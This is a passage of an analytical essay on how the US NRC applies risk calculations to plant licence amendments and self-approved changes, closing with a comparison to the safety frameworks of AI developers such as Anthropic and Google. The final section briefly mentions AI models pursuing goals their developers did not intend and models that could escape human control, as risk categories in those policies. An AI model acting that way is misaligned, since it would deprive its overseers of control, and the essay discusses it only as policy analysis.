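The safety evaluations in which NRC staff explain their approvals are more useful than fleet averages for understanding how the NRC decides a particular request, because they show how reviewers treat results close to a limit. For example, the owners of the Monticello plant in Minnesota and the South Texas plant reworked their risk calculations during the review. At Monticello, the staff rejected part of the final answer but still approved the request.

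### Fewer leak tests at Monticello

In April 2017 the NRC let Monticello's owner test the reactor's containment for leaks every 15 years instead of every 10. In this test, workers fill the sealed containment with pressurised air and measure how much escapes. A longer interval normally affects only LERF, but at Monticello it also affects CDF because the plant's emergency pumps may need containment pressure.

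NRC's *Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant* (2017) describes how the risk estimate changed during the review. The staff asked whether the owner's model covered accidents in which a leak disables the pumps. The owner revised the model and in February 2017 reported a ΔCDF of 2.5 × 10^-6, in Region II. By late March, the owner had revised the model again and lowered the estimate to 4.5 × 10^-7. The new version gave operators credit for cooling the pumps' water or switching to another supply, and assumed that containment cooling would keep the pumps working after a large pipe break.

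The staff found that the owner had not justified the assumption about large breaks, and added back as much as 3.6 × 10^-7. They also rejected a claim that sprays inside the containment would turn some large releases into small ones.

| | Owner's final estimate | NRC staff's estimate | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF | 4.5 × 10^-7 | At most 8.1 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 (very small) |
| ΔLERF | 7.8 × 10^-7 | 1.29 × 10^-6 | 10^-6 (small) |
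| Total LERF | 9.0 × 10^-6 | 1.05 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 (ceiling) |

The staff estimated total CDF at 7.9 × 10^-5, below the ceiling, but they estimated that ΔLERF was in Region I. Total LERF was also slightly above the ceiling with the increase included, from a baseline of about 9.2 × 10^-6. The staff concluded that the request satisfied the guidelines because they did not expect ΔLERF or total LERF to exceed them significantly.

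There are good reasons to accept this use of discretion. The staff's estimate was deliberately pessimistic because it treated every core damage accident caused by lost containment pressure as a large early release. The owner had also measured the increase from an older requirement of three tests in ten years. If the chance of an undetected leak grows in proportion to the interval, the step from 10 to 15 years accounts for only about 5 × 10^-7 of the increase in LERF. When owners measure from the older requirement, they also can't make a large relaxation look small by splitting it into steps.

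The comparison with the ceiling is less convincing. Fires contributed 57 percent of total LERF and nearly two-thirds of total CDF, but the staff had not reviewed the methods in the owner's fire PRA because they thought the application needed only an order-of-magnitude estimate of fire risk. An estimate that rough cannot show whether total LERF is 9 × 10^-6 or twice that.

### Limits for equipment under repair

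Regulatory Guide 1.177 supplements the chart with limits on the risk from a single equipment outage. The analyst multiplies the temporary increase in CDF by the length of the outage to get the added probability of core damage, and does the same for large early releases.

The 1998 version contained the limit of 5 × 10^-7 that GAO cited in the Davis-Besse case. That figure came from an imagined plant whose CDF rises from 10^-4 to 10^-3 per year for five hours:

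9 × 10^-4 per year × 5 hours ÷ 8,760 hours = 5 × 10^-7.

The 2011 revision doubled the limits and allowed more for one-time changes if the owner takes effective measures to reduce the risk.

| Type of change | Added probability of core damage | Added probability of a large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Repair-time change under the 1998 guide | 5 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Permanent or one-time change under the 2011 guide | 10^-6 | 10^-7 |
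| One-time change with effective compensating measures, 2011 guide | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |

A permanent change must also meet the yearly limits on the chart. At the invented Plant C, having one diesel generator out of service adds about 8.4 × 10^-5 per year to CDF. The added probability of core damage would reach 10^-6 after about four days and 10^-5 after 43. The limits therefore allow an ordinary repair, but whether they allow a long one depends on how much the compensating measures reduce the risk.

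### A broken diesel generator at Palo Verde

On 15 December 2016 a connecting rod and piston failed during a test of one of the two emergency diesel generators at Palo Verde Unit 3 in Arizona. The technical specifications allowed ten days for repairs, which was not enough. The NRC reports that it issued an emergency amendment on 23 December extending the limit to 21 days, on the basis of compensating measures. On 4 January 2017 it extended the limit to 62 days, this time on the basis of the plant's calculated risk with those measures in place.

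Under the 2011 limits for one-time changes, a 62-day outage could raise CDF by an average of up to 5.9 × 10^-5 per year if the compensating measures were effective, and by up to 5.9 × 10^-6 per year otherwise. At Plant C, a 62-day outage without such measures would add a core damage probability of 1.4 × 10^-5, which exceeds both limits.

Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in the region, filed formal dissents arguing that the agency should not have approved either extension, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. Randazzo (2017), in *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup*, reported that the reactor ran for 57 days without the generator. NRC officials told him they had carefully reviewed the risks.

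The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* accuses the agency of contradicting its own precedents. In February 2007 the NRC had issued a "White" finding, the second-lowest of its four grades of significance, over an inoperable diesel generator at the same reactor. The two decisions can be consistent, because an inspection finding concerns an owner's past performance, while an amendment concerns future operation with precautions in place. The article also notes that the reactor's original licence allowed a generator to be out of service for 72 hours. The NRC extended this to ten days in 2006, and the emergency amendment allowed about 20 times the original period.

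### Repair times that depend on the plant's condition

Most repair times in the technical specifications are fixed, regardless of what other equipment is out of service. An owner can apply for an amendment to use risk-informed completion times, which means it calculates how long each repair may take. Once the NRC approves the method, the owner can apply it without asking permission for each extension.

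*Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026) compares the accumulated risk to a tank filling up. When the added probability of core damage reaches 10^-6, the owner must take measures such as briefing operators or working around the clock. The owner must return the equipment to service within 30 days, and before the total reaches 10^-5.

At Plant C, an outage of the one generator would use up the allowance in 43 days, so the 30-day limit would apply first. If a second failure raised the addition to CDF to 3 × 10^-4 per year, the allowance would last 12 days. Adjusting the time to the plant's condition is an advantage over fixed times, which can be unnecessarily short when all other equipment works and too long when some of it does not.

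The allowance is large, however, because using all of it once adds as much core damage probability as a year of the largest increase in Region II. It therefore matters how often an owner uses it. The NRC later approved such a programme at Palo Verde, but the 30-day limit would have been too short for the 2016 repair.

### Fire protection under NFPA 805

The NRC's traditional fire rules are meant to ensure that enough equipment survives a fire to shut the reactor down safely. For example, an owner may have to separate the cables of two pumps that back each other up. Since July 2004, owners have been able to follow the NFPA 805 standard instead, which lets them use risk calculations. To encourage them to switch, the NRC offered enforcement discretion, meaning it would not penalise certain violations.

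Switching to the alternate fire protection rule requires a licence amendment. According to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Alternate Fire Protection Rule*, the plant's owner reviews its existing fire programme for possible violations of the old rules. It can then modify the plant to comply, or use engineering analysis to show that the risk is acceptable.

Fire can account for much of a plant's total risk, so the ceiling may be relevant to these requests. At Monticello, fires contributed about six times as much to CDF as equipment failures and other internal events.

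A hypothetical Plant E has a CDF of 8.5 × 10^-5, most of it from fires, and cables in several rooms break the separation rules. These violations add 1.4 × 10^-5 compared with a fully compliant version of the plant, which is in Region I. The owner reroutes the cables in the worst room, which removes 8 × 10^-6 and leaves an increase of 6 × 10^-6, in Region II. It also installs a backup pump that the rules do not require, which lowers the risk from fires by 9 × 10^-6.

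The formal net change is a decrease of 3 × 10^-6. The actual decrease is larger because the violations already existed. Plant E's CDF falls from 8.5 × 10^-5 to 6.8 × 10^-5, although some cables still do not meet the old rules. The offset is also reasonable under the guide, since the cables and the pump both affect fire risk.

Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, reported that about 50 plants had adopted the standard or were adopting it. They wrote that preparing a fire PRA could cost more than $6 million and that most of the owners saw no clear business benefit. They also reported that the industry believed the analyses substantially overestimated fire risk. If the industry was right, pessimistic modelling may explain why some plants are near the ceiling, but this needs checking plant by plant.

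### Insulation debris at South Texas

If a large pipe breaks inside a containment, the escaping steam can tear insulation off nearby pipes. This debris can clog the strainers in front of the emergency pumps that later recirculate water from the containment floor. Fine fibres can also pass through the strainers and restrict the flow of water around the fuel. In 2004 the NRC asked owners of pressurised water reactors, the most common US type, to examine this problem.

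The South Texas Project, a plant with two such reactors, replaced its 56-square-foot strainers with 1,880-square-foot ones. Its traditional analysis still could not show that cooling would continue after some of the largest pipe breaks. The owner could either remove insulation or argue that such breaks were too rare to justify removing it.

The owner's first method simulated pipe breaks of many sizes and the movement of the debris, then fed the results into the PRA. In 2011 this gave a CDF contribution of 5.0 × 10^-7 and a LERF contribution of 3.1 × 10^-10. The increases were very small, but NRC staff were not satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. They doubted that existing tests could support the formulas for how debris blocks a strainer. Resolving this might have taken many years of testing, according to Billings, Kaspar and Kee in *Generic Safety Issue 191*.

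In late 2014 the team switched to a simpler method. They had already tested the strainers with about 192 pounds of fine fibre. For each of roughly 628 possible break locations, they looked for the smallest break that would produce more fine fibre than that. At 575 locations, no break would. At each of the other 53, they assumed that this smallest break or any larger one would damage the core, and they added up the frequencies of those breaks.

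The final contributions were 1.5 × 10^-7 for CDF and 3.75 × 10^-10 for LERF, both in Region III, so the request did not depend on the plant's baseline. The result had hardly changed in practice, but reviewers could now check it without accepting a detailed simulation of the debris. The method made about half of the NRC's original 300 or more questions irrelevant, though the owner answered about 390 in all.

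The NRC approved the amendment in July 2017. It also had to grant exemptions because it had interpreted its cooling rules as requiring a traditional analysis. The staff concluded that the request met all five principles, with the exemptions satisfying the first (NRC, *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2*, 2017). The amendment allows up to 90 days to resolve problems with debris, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

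Billings and colleagues, two of whom worked for the owner, estimate that leaving the insulation in place saved about $43 million and spared workers a combined radiation dose of 176 rem. They conclude that the safety benefit of removing it would not have justified the exposure.

A rough calculation supports them. On the usual assumption that each rem adds about one in 2,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer, the 176 rem from removing the insulation would cause an expected 0.09 deaths. Over another 30 years, the debris problem would cause an expected 9 × 10^-6 core damage accidents at the two reactors. An accident would therefore have to kill almost 10,000 people for the removal to prevent more deaths than it caused. If the true core damage frequency were 100 times the estimate, the threshold would be about 100 deaths.

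### A quicker review for minor safety issues

The South Texas review took years to resolve an issue whose risk both sides considered very small. The NRC has since created a streamlined review called the Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations. An owner can use it for a minor problem, such as one an inspector has found, when the fix would cost more than the safety benefit seems to justify.

*Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) requires that the issue add less than 10^-7 per year to CDF and less than 10^-8 per year to LERF, a tenth of the Region III limits. The analyst compares the plant as it is with a fully compliant plant, and may not take credit for measures proposed to offset the risk.

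A panel of plant experts also answers five questions about accident frequency, equipment and staff, consequences, barriers against a release, and defence in depth or safety margins. If the issue worsens any of these more than minimally, the owner cannot use the process. If the harm is minimal, the owner must consider lasting ways to reduce it, such as a change in procedures.

The process is also stricter than Region III because the plant's total CDF and LERF, including the proposed change, must be below the ceilings. This restores the absolute criterion that the NRC largely dropped in 1998 for very small increases. Restoring it is sensible when the aim is a faster review, and the plants that qualify should already have suitable PRAs. To qualify, they normally need an approved programme for risk-informed completion times and an expert panel.

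The 2021 guidelines excluded changes to technical specifications, but the NRC has evidently widened the process since then. On 31 July 2025 the operator of the Diablo Canyon plant in California asked to use the process to change the plant's technical specifications for diesel generators. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which covers April to September 2025, records no decision on that request. It also mentions a planned request for the cooling equipment at the Harris plant in North Carolina. In August 2025 NRC staff held two workshops with industry, mainly on using the process more widely.

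### What the approval figures reveal

By the end of September 2025, owners had submitted applications covering 71 reactors for risk-informed completion times. The NRC had approved 65 and was reviewing the other six. For a separate programme that lets owners relax the treatment of less important equipment, it had approved 67 of 73 applications and was reviewing the rest. Neither count includes a refusal, although the totals may omit withdrawn applications. The counts contain no risk figures for individual plants, so they do not show how close recent applicants were to the ceiling.

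The limits may have an effect even without refusals, because owners know them before they apply and can drop a proposal that looks unlikely to pass. Owners often meet the staff beforehand, and during a review they can refine the analysis or change the method, as at Monticello and South Texas. But reluctance among the staff to refuse anyone could also explain the lack of refusals. Information about proposals that owners abandoned would help to distinguish these explanations.

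No public count of requests by region appears to exist, so the common impression that most are in Region III is hard to verify. South Texas qualified on both CDF and LERF, while Monticello qualified only on CDF.

None of these cases shows the ceiling stopping a request. At Monticello, the staff estimated that total LERF after the change would exceed the ceiling, but still approved the amendment. The ceiling may have more influence before owners apply, by encouraging them to modify the plant or refine a pessimistic fire model. It is also an explicit condition of the streamlined review. These effects could be important, but they are much harder to observe than a refusal.

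### Costs, savings and the critics' case

The savings are easier to find in particular projects than across the industry. Kee and Johnson estimate that maintaining a PRA at a two-reactor site costs about $1 million a year. Using the PRA to test equipment less often might save up to $250,000 a year, but only if the owner reduced its labour costs.

They also looked for shutdowns since 2006 that flexible repair times could have prevented, but only two of the nine they list qualified. The other seven were caused by leaks from the reactor cooling system, which the programme does not cover. This count probably understates the benefit because it leaves out maintenance that owners can now do while the reactor is running. Weglian credits this kind of maintenance and the Maintenance Rule with shorter refuelling shutdowns and higher electricity output.

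The amendments at Monticello, Palo Verde and South Texas fit Lochbaum's criticism that the NRC uses PRA to relax requirements, since each relaxed a requirement or let the owner avoid work that the traditional rules called for. This is partly because owners apply voluntarily and pay for the analysis, which gives them little reason to request stricter rules.

The criticism is weaker when an owner improves the plant to win approval, as it can under NFPA 805, or when a relaxation avoids a greater harm, as the radiation doses at South Texas suggest. Kee and Johnson, writing from the industry's side, see a related conflict between owners, who want PRA to reduce costs, and the NRC, which is more interested in finding accidents the designers overlooked. An approved amendment shows that the owner got what it wanted, but is much weaker evidence that anyone looked as hard for places where the plant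 needed strengthening.

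## Changes that operators may approve themselves

Nuclear plant owners can make some changes, such as replacing components and rewriting procedures, without asking the NRC for a licence amendment. They decide which changes need approval by applying the test in section 50.59 of the agency's regulations. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting owners base part of that decision on their own calculations of CDF and LERF.

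### The test in section 50.59

An owner must apply for an amendment if a change would alter the technical specifications, however small its effect. Plant C's owner, for example, could not itself approve longer generator repairs, because the technical specifications set the time allowed for them.

For other changes to the equipment and procedures described in the final safety analysis report, the owner works through eight criteria. It must seek an amendment if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in any of the following:

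- the frequency of an accident that the report evaluates
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

The other four criteria make no exception for minimal effects. The owner needs approval if the change could create a new type of accident, could create a malfunction with a new result, would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding, or departs from a method of calculation in the report.

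Before 1999 the rule required NRC approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. Owners applied the old criteria inconsistently, so the NRC rewrote them. The Commission did not let owners use PRA results for the new test but recognised that this might become possible later, as the NRC noted in its 2026 proposal.

Section 50.59 determines only who must approve a change. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) stresses that the section does not determine whether the change is safe or acceptable overall. An owner whose change passes all eight criteria must still comply with every other regulation, and even an excellent improvement may need a license amendment.

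### How the industry interprets "minimal"

The institute's older guidelines, NEI 96-07, explain how to apply the rule at existing plants, and the NRC endorsed them in 2000. Engineering judgement is often enough, for instance when a change has a negligible effect on how often an accident happens. The guidelines also give numbers for owners who calculate the effect.

| What the change affects | Largest increase that counts as minimal |
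|---|---|
| Accident frequency | 10 percent, or any increase that leaves the frequency below 10^-6 per year |
| Likelihood of an equipment malfunction | A doubling |
| Radiation dose from an accident | 10 percent of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit, provided the dose stays within any stricter guideline for that accident |

The dose test combines an absolute and an incremental criterion in one formula. Each change may raise the calculated dose by at most a tenth of the gap between that dose and the limit. If the limit is 25 rem and the calculated dose is 15 rem, the operator may add up to 1 rem. If it adds the full amount, the next change starts from 16 rem and may add only 0.9 rem. Because the allowance shrinks as the dose rises, no number of minimal increases can take the dose over the limit.

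The frequency test, by contrast, allows an increase equal to a percentage of the current frequency, so each increase makes the next permitted increase slightly larger. Eight successive increases of 9 percent would almost double the frequency of an accident. Owners must send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every two years, but the rule does not limit the total increase.

### Why a minimal increase may not be a very small one

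Region III limits the change in a plant's total CDF and LERF, while section 50.59 sets criteria for particular accidents and pieces of equipment, so either test can be stricter.

Suppose the owner of the two diesel generators replaces their starting motors with a less reliable model, which raises each generator's unavailability from 0.03 to 0.038. That is well short of a doubling, but the frequency of losing both the grid and the generators rises by 29 percent, from 5.7 × 10^-5 to 7.3 × 10^-5 per year. Because this increase exceeds 10 percent, the owner needs approval. NEI 96-07 warns about almost the same case. To stay within 10 percent, each generator's unavailability could rise only to 0.033. That would add about 5.7 × 10^-7 to CDF, a little over half the increase allowed in Region III.

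An accident that happens once in 100 years and damages the core one time in 500 contributes 2 × 10^-5 to CDF. A 9 percent increase in its frequency would count as minimal, although it adds 1.8 × 10^-6 to CDF. This is a Region II increase, but at Plant D, which is above the ceiling, it would be in Region I. If the change met the other criteria, Plant D's owner could therefore approve on its own a change that the NRC would not normally consider in a risk-informed application.

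The mismatch arose because the NRC designed the eight criteria to protect the assumptions on which it licensed the plant, not to control total risk. The agency also wrote them for owners who might have no PRA.

### Why the limits are firm without a reviewer

Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats the same numerical limits as indicative when NRC staff review a request, but as firm when an owner approves its own change.

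A reviewer can look at evidence outside the PRA and has no financial interest in the answer. At Monticello, NRC staff could accept a ΔLERF above the guideline partly because they knew how pessimistic their estimate was. If owners had the same discretion, each could use a pessimistic assumption in its own model to justify a result slightly over the limit. Inspectors can also enforce a firm limit by checking whether the owner's figure was below it, without debating the owner's judgement.

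The NRC has also set lower limits for self-approval. Under the standard licence condition for plants that use the NFPA 805 fire standard, an owner may make certain changes to its fire protection programme if they add less than 10^-7 per year to CDF and less than 10^-8 per year to LERF, a tenth of the Region III limits. The lower threshold leaves room for error. If an owner calculates a CDF increase of 9 × 10^-8 and is wrong by a factor of ten, the true increase is still below the Region III limit of 10^-6. If the threshold were 10^-6, the same error could mean a true increase near the top of Region II.

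### The proposal of July 2026

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible, realistic risks. In response, the agency proposed a package that would add a paragraph, 50.59(e), giving owners another way to apply the first two criteria, which cover accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. Owners could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in either was no more than minimal. The other six criteria would stay in place, and owners could keep using the existing methods.

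The NRC sets three conditions for operators to approve changes themselves. The PRA must have suitable scope and quality, meaning that it fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted it in an earlier approved application. It must also produce suitable measures of risk, which for a traditional PRA are CDF, LERF and the changes in them. Finally, the change must maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

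In its explanation of the new paragraph, the NRC says that owners could reasonably judge that a "very small" increase in risk does not undermine the plant's safety basis. Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses that term for Region III, but the NRC does not expressly adopt the Region III numbers or give any other numerical threshold for CDF or LERF. It also does not describe a ceiling on total risk or a duty to add up earlier changes. For guidance, it refers to DG-1466, a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187, in which it endorses NEI 96-07.

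The agency argues that using calculated risk would make decisions more consistent and predictable, and would let owners and reviewers concentrate on what matters. A PRA can also reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses. The agency's argument is persuasive where the old criteria give odd results. For example, if a component contributes almost nothing to risk, a possible tripling of its failure rate gives its owner little reason to seek an amendment.

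But CDF and LERF cannot replace the frequencies of all accidents. Dropping a fuel assembly outside the reactor may release radioactive material without damaging the core, so a change could make such accidents more common but leave both measures the same. The condition that the PRA fully cover the change should keep owners from using the new route in such cases, if they apply it strictly.

The condition about earlier acceptance is weaker, because a model good enough for setting repair times may be poor at predicting the effect of a new control system. Under the proposal, the owner would decide whether the model covered the new change.

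A second proposal concerns the eighth criterion. An owner now generally needs NRC approval to adopt a new method for the analyses in its safety report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. The NRC argues that this discourages owners from adopting better computer models. Under the proposal, owners could change methods under an approved programme for checking a model's code, comparing the model with evidence and estimating its uncertainty. The NRC would review the programme in advance instead of reviewing each new method.

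This matters for the risk-based route because traditional analyses help to show that a change preserves the plant's safety margins. An owner could adopt a new method that calculates a larger margin, then make a plant change that uses some of it. This does no harm if the old method was too pessimistic, but if the new method is too optimistic, the extra margin is overstated and the case for the change is wrong.

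### A stricter test in the same package

Elsewhere in the package, the NRC proposes a more complete set of risk limits. Section 50.46a would offer owners alternative rules for emergency cooling, with more realistic analysis of the largest, rarest pipe breaks. Owners could then make changes that the present cooling rules prohibit, some without individual approval.

For a self-approved change, the NRC defines a minimal increase as less than 10^-7 per reactor-year for core damage frequency and less than 10^-8 for large early release frequency. The operator would first need approval for its evaluation process. It could not offset an increase with an unrelated improvement unless the NRC reviewed the combination. The change would also have to satisfy section 50.59.

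Larger changes would go to the NRC. The combined increase from all changes made under section 50.46a would have to stay very small, up to 10^-6 for CDF and 10^-7 for LERF, and the plant's overall risk would have to stay small. The agency explains that comparing each change with the limit separately would not adequately control a series of increases, a gap that Regulatory Guide 1.174 left open in 1998.

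The limit for these changes is also strict because the Region II limit could let an owner justify giving up almost all protection against breaks above the proposed size, simply because they are rare. Such breaks would happen about 10^-5 times a year, so even if every one damaged the core, they would add only about 10^-5 to CDF, which Region II could allow. In 2007, during an earlier attempt at the rule, the Commission told its staff to allow only very small increases.

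| Route | Limit on the increase | Test of total risk | Control on accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 50.59 with NEI 96-07 | 10 percent for an accident's frequency, with an exception below 10^-6 per year | None | Summary reports to the NRC |
| Region III, with NRC review | 10^-6 for CDF, 10^-7 for LERF | Only if the total seems considerably above the ceiling | Tracking, with no fixed limit on the sum |
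| Proposed 50.59(e) | No figure in the NRC's explanation | None described there | None described there |
| Proposed 50.46a, owner approves | 10^-7 for CDF, 10^-8 for LERF | No separate test described | Periodic reports to the NRC |
| Proposed 50.46a, NRC approves | 10^-6 for CDF, 10^-7 for LERF, for all such changes together | Overall risk must stay small | The limit applies to the running total |

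Even under section 50.46a, an owner would have to compare the running total with the limit only when it made a change with a more than minimal increase. Eleven self-approved changes that each raised CDF by 9.5 × 10^-8 would add 1.05 × 10^-6 in total without triggering the comparison. The NRC acknowledges that minimal increases could add up, but expects most to be much smaller than the limit. It would rely on the periodic reports to identify an unusually large number of them.

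### Reactions and status

The NRC's chairman presented the whole package as a way to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. The agency estimates that the package would save industry and the NRC a total of $1.86 billion, or about $800 million at a 7 percent discount rate.

Others worried about oversight. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned against letting the wider overhaul of NRC rules damage public confidence in the agency's independence. According to McGuire's summary, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked the NRC to keep adequate guardrails and avoid contradictions between overlapping rules. Both were commenting on the reforms in general, but their concerns are also relevant to self-approval. For example, if DG-1466 set a higher threshold for a "minimal" increase than section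 50.46a does, "minimal" would have two numerical meanings in one set of regulations.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 31 August, according to a forum post summarising a news report (Marlin, 2026, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*). The package still appeared to be a proposal in early December 2026, so owners had to keep using the existing section 50.59.

### Reactors licensed on the basis of a PRA

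Some new reactors already have a risk-informed alternative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) announced Regulatory Guide 1.261 in June. The guide endorses, with some clarifications, the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2024 procedure, NEI 22-05. It applies to reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water and whose owners used a newer method, NEI 18-04, to prepare their licence applications.

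Under that method, the PRA largely determines which accidents the plant must withstand and which equipment counts as important. The criteria in section 50.59 are based on a more traditional safety analysis and may not suit such a plant. An owner who wants to use NEI 22-05 must therefore request an exemption from all or part of section 50.59 and a licence condition that substitutes the new procedure.

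The absolute tests come from the original licensing method. Each type of event must meet a frequency-consequence target, which requires more harmful events to be rarer. All the plant's events together must also meet cumulative limits, which include the NRC's health objectives for early death and cancer. Unlike the ceilings for CDF and LERF, these limits apply directly to the risk of death, so they can be used for a reactor whose core cannot melt in the usual sense.

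The incremental part comes from section 50.59. The Nuclear Energy Institute kept the rule's basic logic and adapted the older guidelines into nine criteria for judging how a change affects the plant. One of its examples is the discovery of a new flooding sequence that matters to risk. A test of total risk alone could miss such a sequence if the total stayed well below the limit.

Keeping both kinds of test matters most at very safe reactors, an issue NRC staff raised in 2010. With only an absolute test, the owner of a plant whose risk of early death is 1 percent of the health objective could multiply that risk by 50 before the NRC learned of the change.

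The procedure also relies on owners to keep their PRAs accurate. In the draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff wrote that owners would need other controls, such as a programme to keep equipment reliable. The staff expected to write more guidance on maintaining PRAs and monitoring performance. These plants have little or no operating history, so an owner's first failure estimates may be badly wrong.

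### When the owner calculates its own risk

Self-approval has safety benefits as well as lower costs. The owner's engineers usually know the plant better than a reviewer does, and many of the changes they make are improvements that an amendment would delay. NRC staff who don't have to review trivial changes have more time for serious ones. As with the increases that Holahan defended in 1996, a calculated increase in risk may be easier to control than one that an engineer judges to be minimal.

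Changes that operators approve themselves get no independent check beforehand. Monticello's owner revised its risk model only after NRC staff questioned what the model covered. The plant change in that case required a license amendment, but a similar problem in a self-approved change might go unnoticed.

Even an honest owner can understate the total risk added by the changes it approves itself. Suppose an owner considers 20 changes, each of which would really add 1.2 × 10^-6 to CDF. Half of its estimates are 30 percent too low and half are 30 percent too high. With a self-approval limit of 10^-6, the owner approves the ten changes it estimated at 8.4 × 10^-7 and sends the other ten to the NRC. Its records then show a self-approved increase of 8.4 × 10^-6, but the true figure is 1.2 × 10^-5. The records are too low because only the underestimated changes fell below the limit, even though the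 owner's errors were balanced overall. Any tendency to favour convenient assumptions would make the gap larger.

Checking that the owner followed its procedure would not reveal underestimated risk increases, since every approved estimate is below the limit. The NRC would have to recalculate some of the increases with its own risk models. A random sample would be better than one restricted to results near the limit, because the worst omissions can produce estimates close to zero.

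## Absolute and marginal risk tests in current AI policy

The companies that develop the most capable AI models largely write their own limits, whereas a nuclear plant owner that approves its own changes must work within limits set or endorsed by the NRC. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. These frameworks began as voluntary policies and became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

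These policies contain both absolute and incremental tests, but the increment, usually called "marginal risk", tends to have a different baseline from ΔCDF. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the baseline is the same plant before the change. In AI policy, it is usually the world as it already is, including search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. A plant owner cannot excuse an increase in CDF by pointing to a more dangerous plant elsewhere, but an AI developer can make a similar argument with some justification, because a person planning an attack can choose among models.

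### Anthropic's move away from an absolute promise

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used an absolute test. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that the company had promised to "reduce our models' absolute risk levels to acceptable levels" whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

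The absolute test remains, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. For example, once models can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet several of these recommendations but does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

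It promises to publish an assessment every three to six months of the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its precautions, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution to the industry's total is small.

The policy sets no numerical limit, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rose from "very low" in February to "low". Under its guidelines, the NRC would treat such an increase according to its size, but readers cannot tell from the words alone whether the risk grew by half or tenfold.

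Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must also describe:

- how its models and precautions compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
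- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. A high total risk therefore brings more scrutiny, as it does near a boundary on the NRC's chart, but the policy has no equivalent of Region I.

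Anthropic's specific commitments about competitors mostly make its policy stricter. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. If a close competitor has weak protections, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" pausing.

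One less prominent provision is closer to the NRC's incremental test. Under it, once Anthropic has described its precautions in a report, it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes to them do not significantly increase risk. The increase is measured from the company's own earlier position, regardless of what competitors do.

### Google's two baselines

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google first tests whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", at which, without precautions, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets lower levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. If a model has reached none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable.

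If a model has reached a critical capability level that involves misuse, Google may release it after judging the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment depends partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

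Google uses two baselines for the same danger. It defines the misuse levels by the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, which is a fixed baseline. When deciding whether to release a model, it may compare the model with those competitors have already made public, and that baseline rises with each poorly protected release. A model could therefore add a great deal of harm compared with a world without generative AI, but almost none compared with the models already available.

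The same reasoning applies to security against theft. Google recommends a level of security for each critical capability but may accept less if comparable public models have weaker security, since thieves could get the same capability elsewhere. It may also accept less if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) outweigh the risks.

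For models that could accelerate AI research or escape human control, Google does not include competitors' models among the factors for judging deployment precautions. It does not explain the difference. Plausibly, it is because a criminal who cannot use one chatbot can switch to another, while a misaligned model inside Google's own systems adds a danger that no competitor's model would have created there.

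Neither baseline has a numerical limit. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement and says precautions should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". In the newsletter frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the new version as an improvement but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

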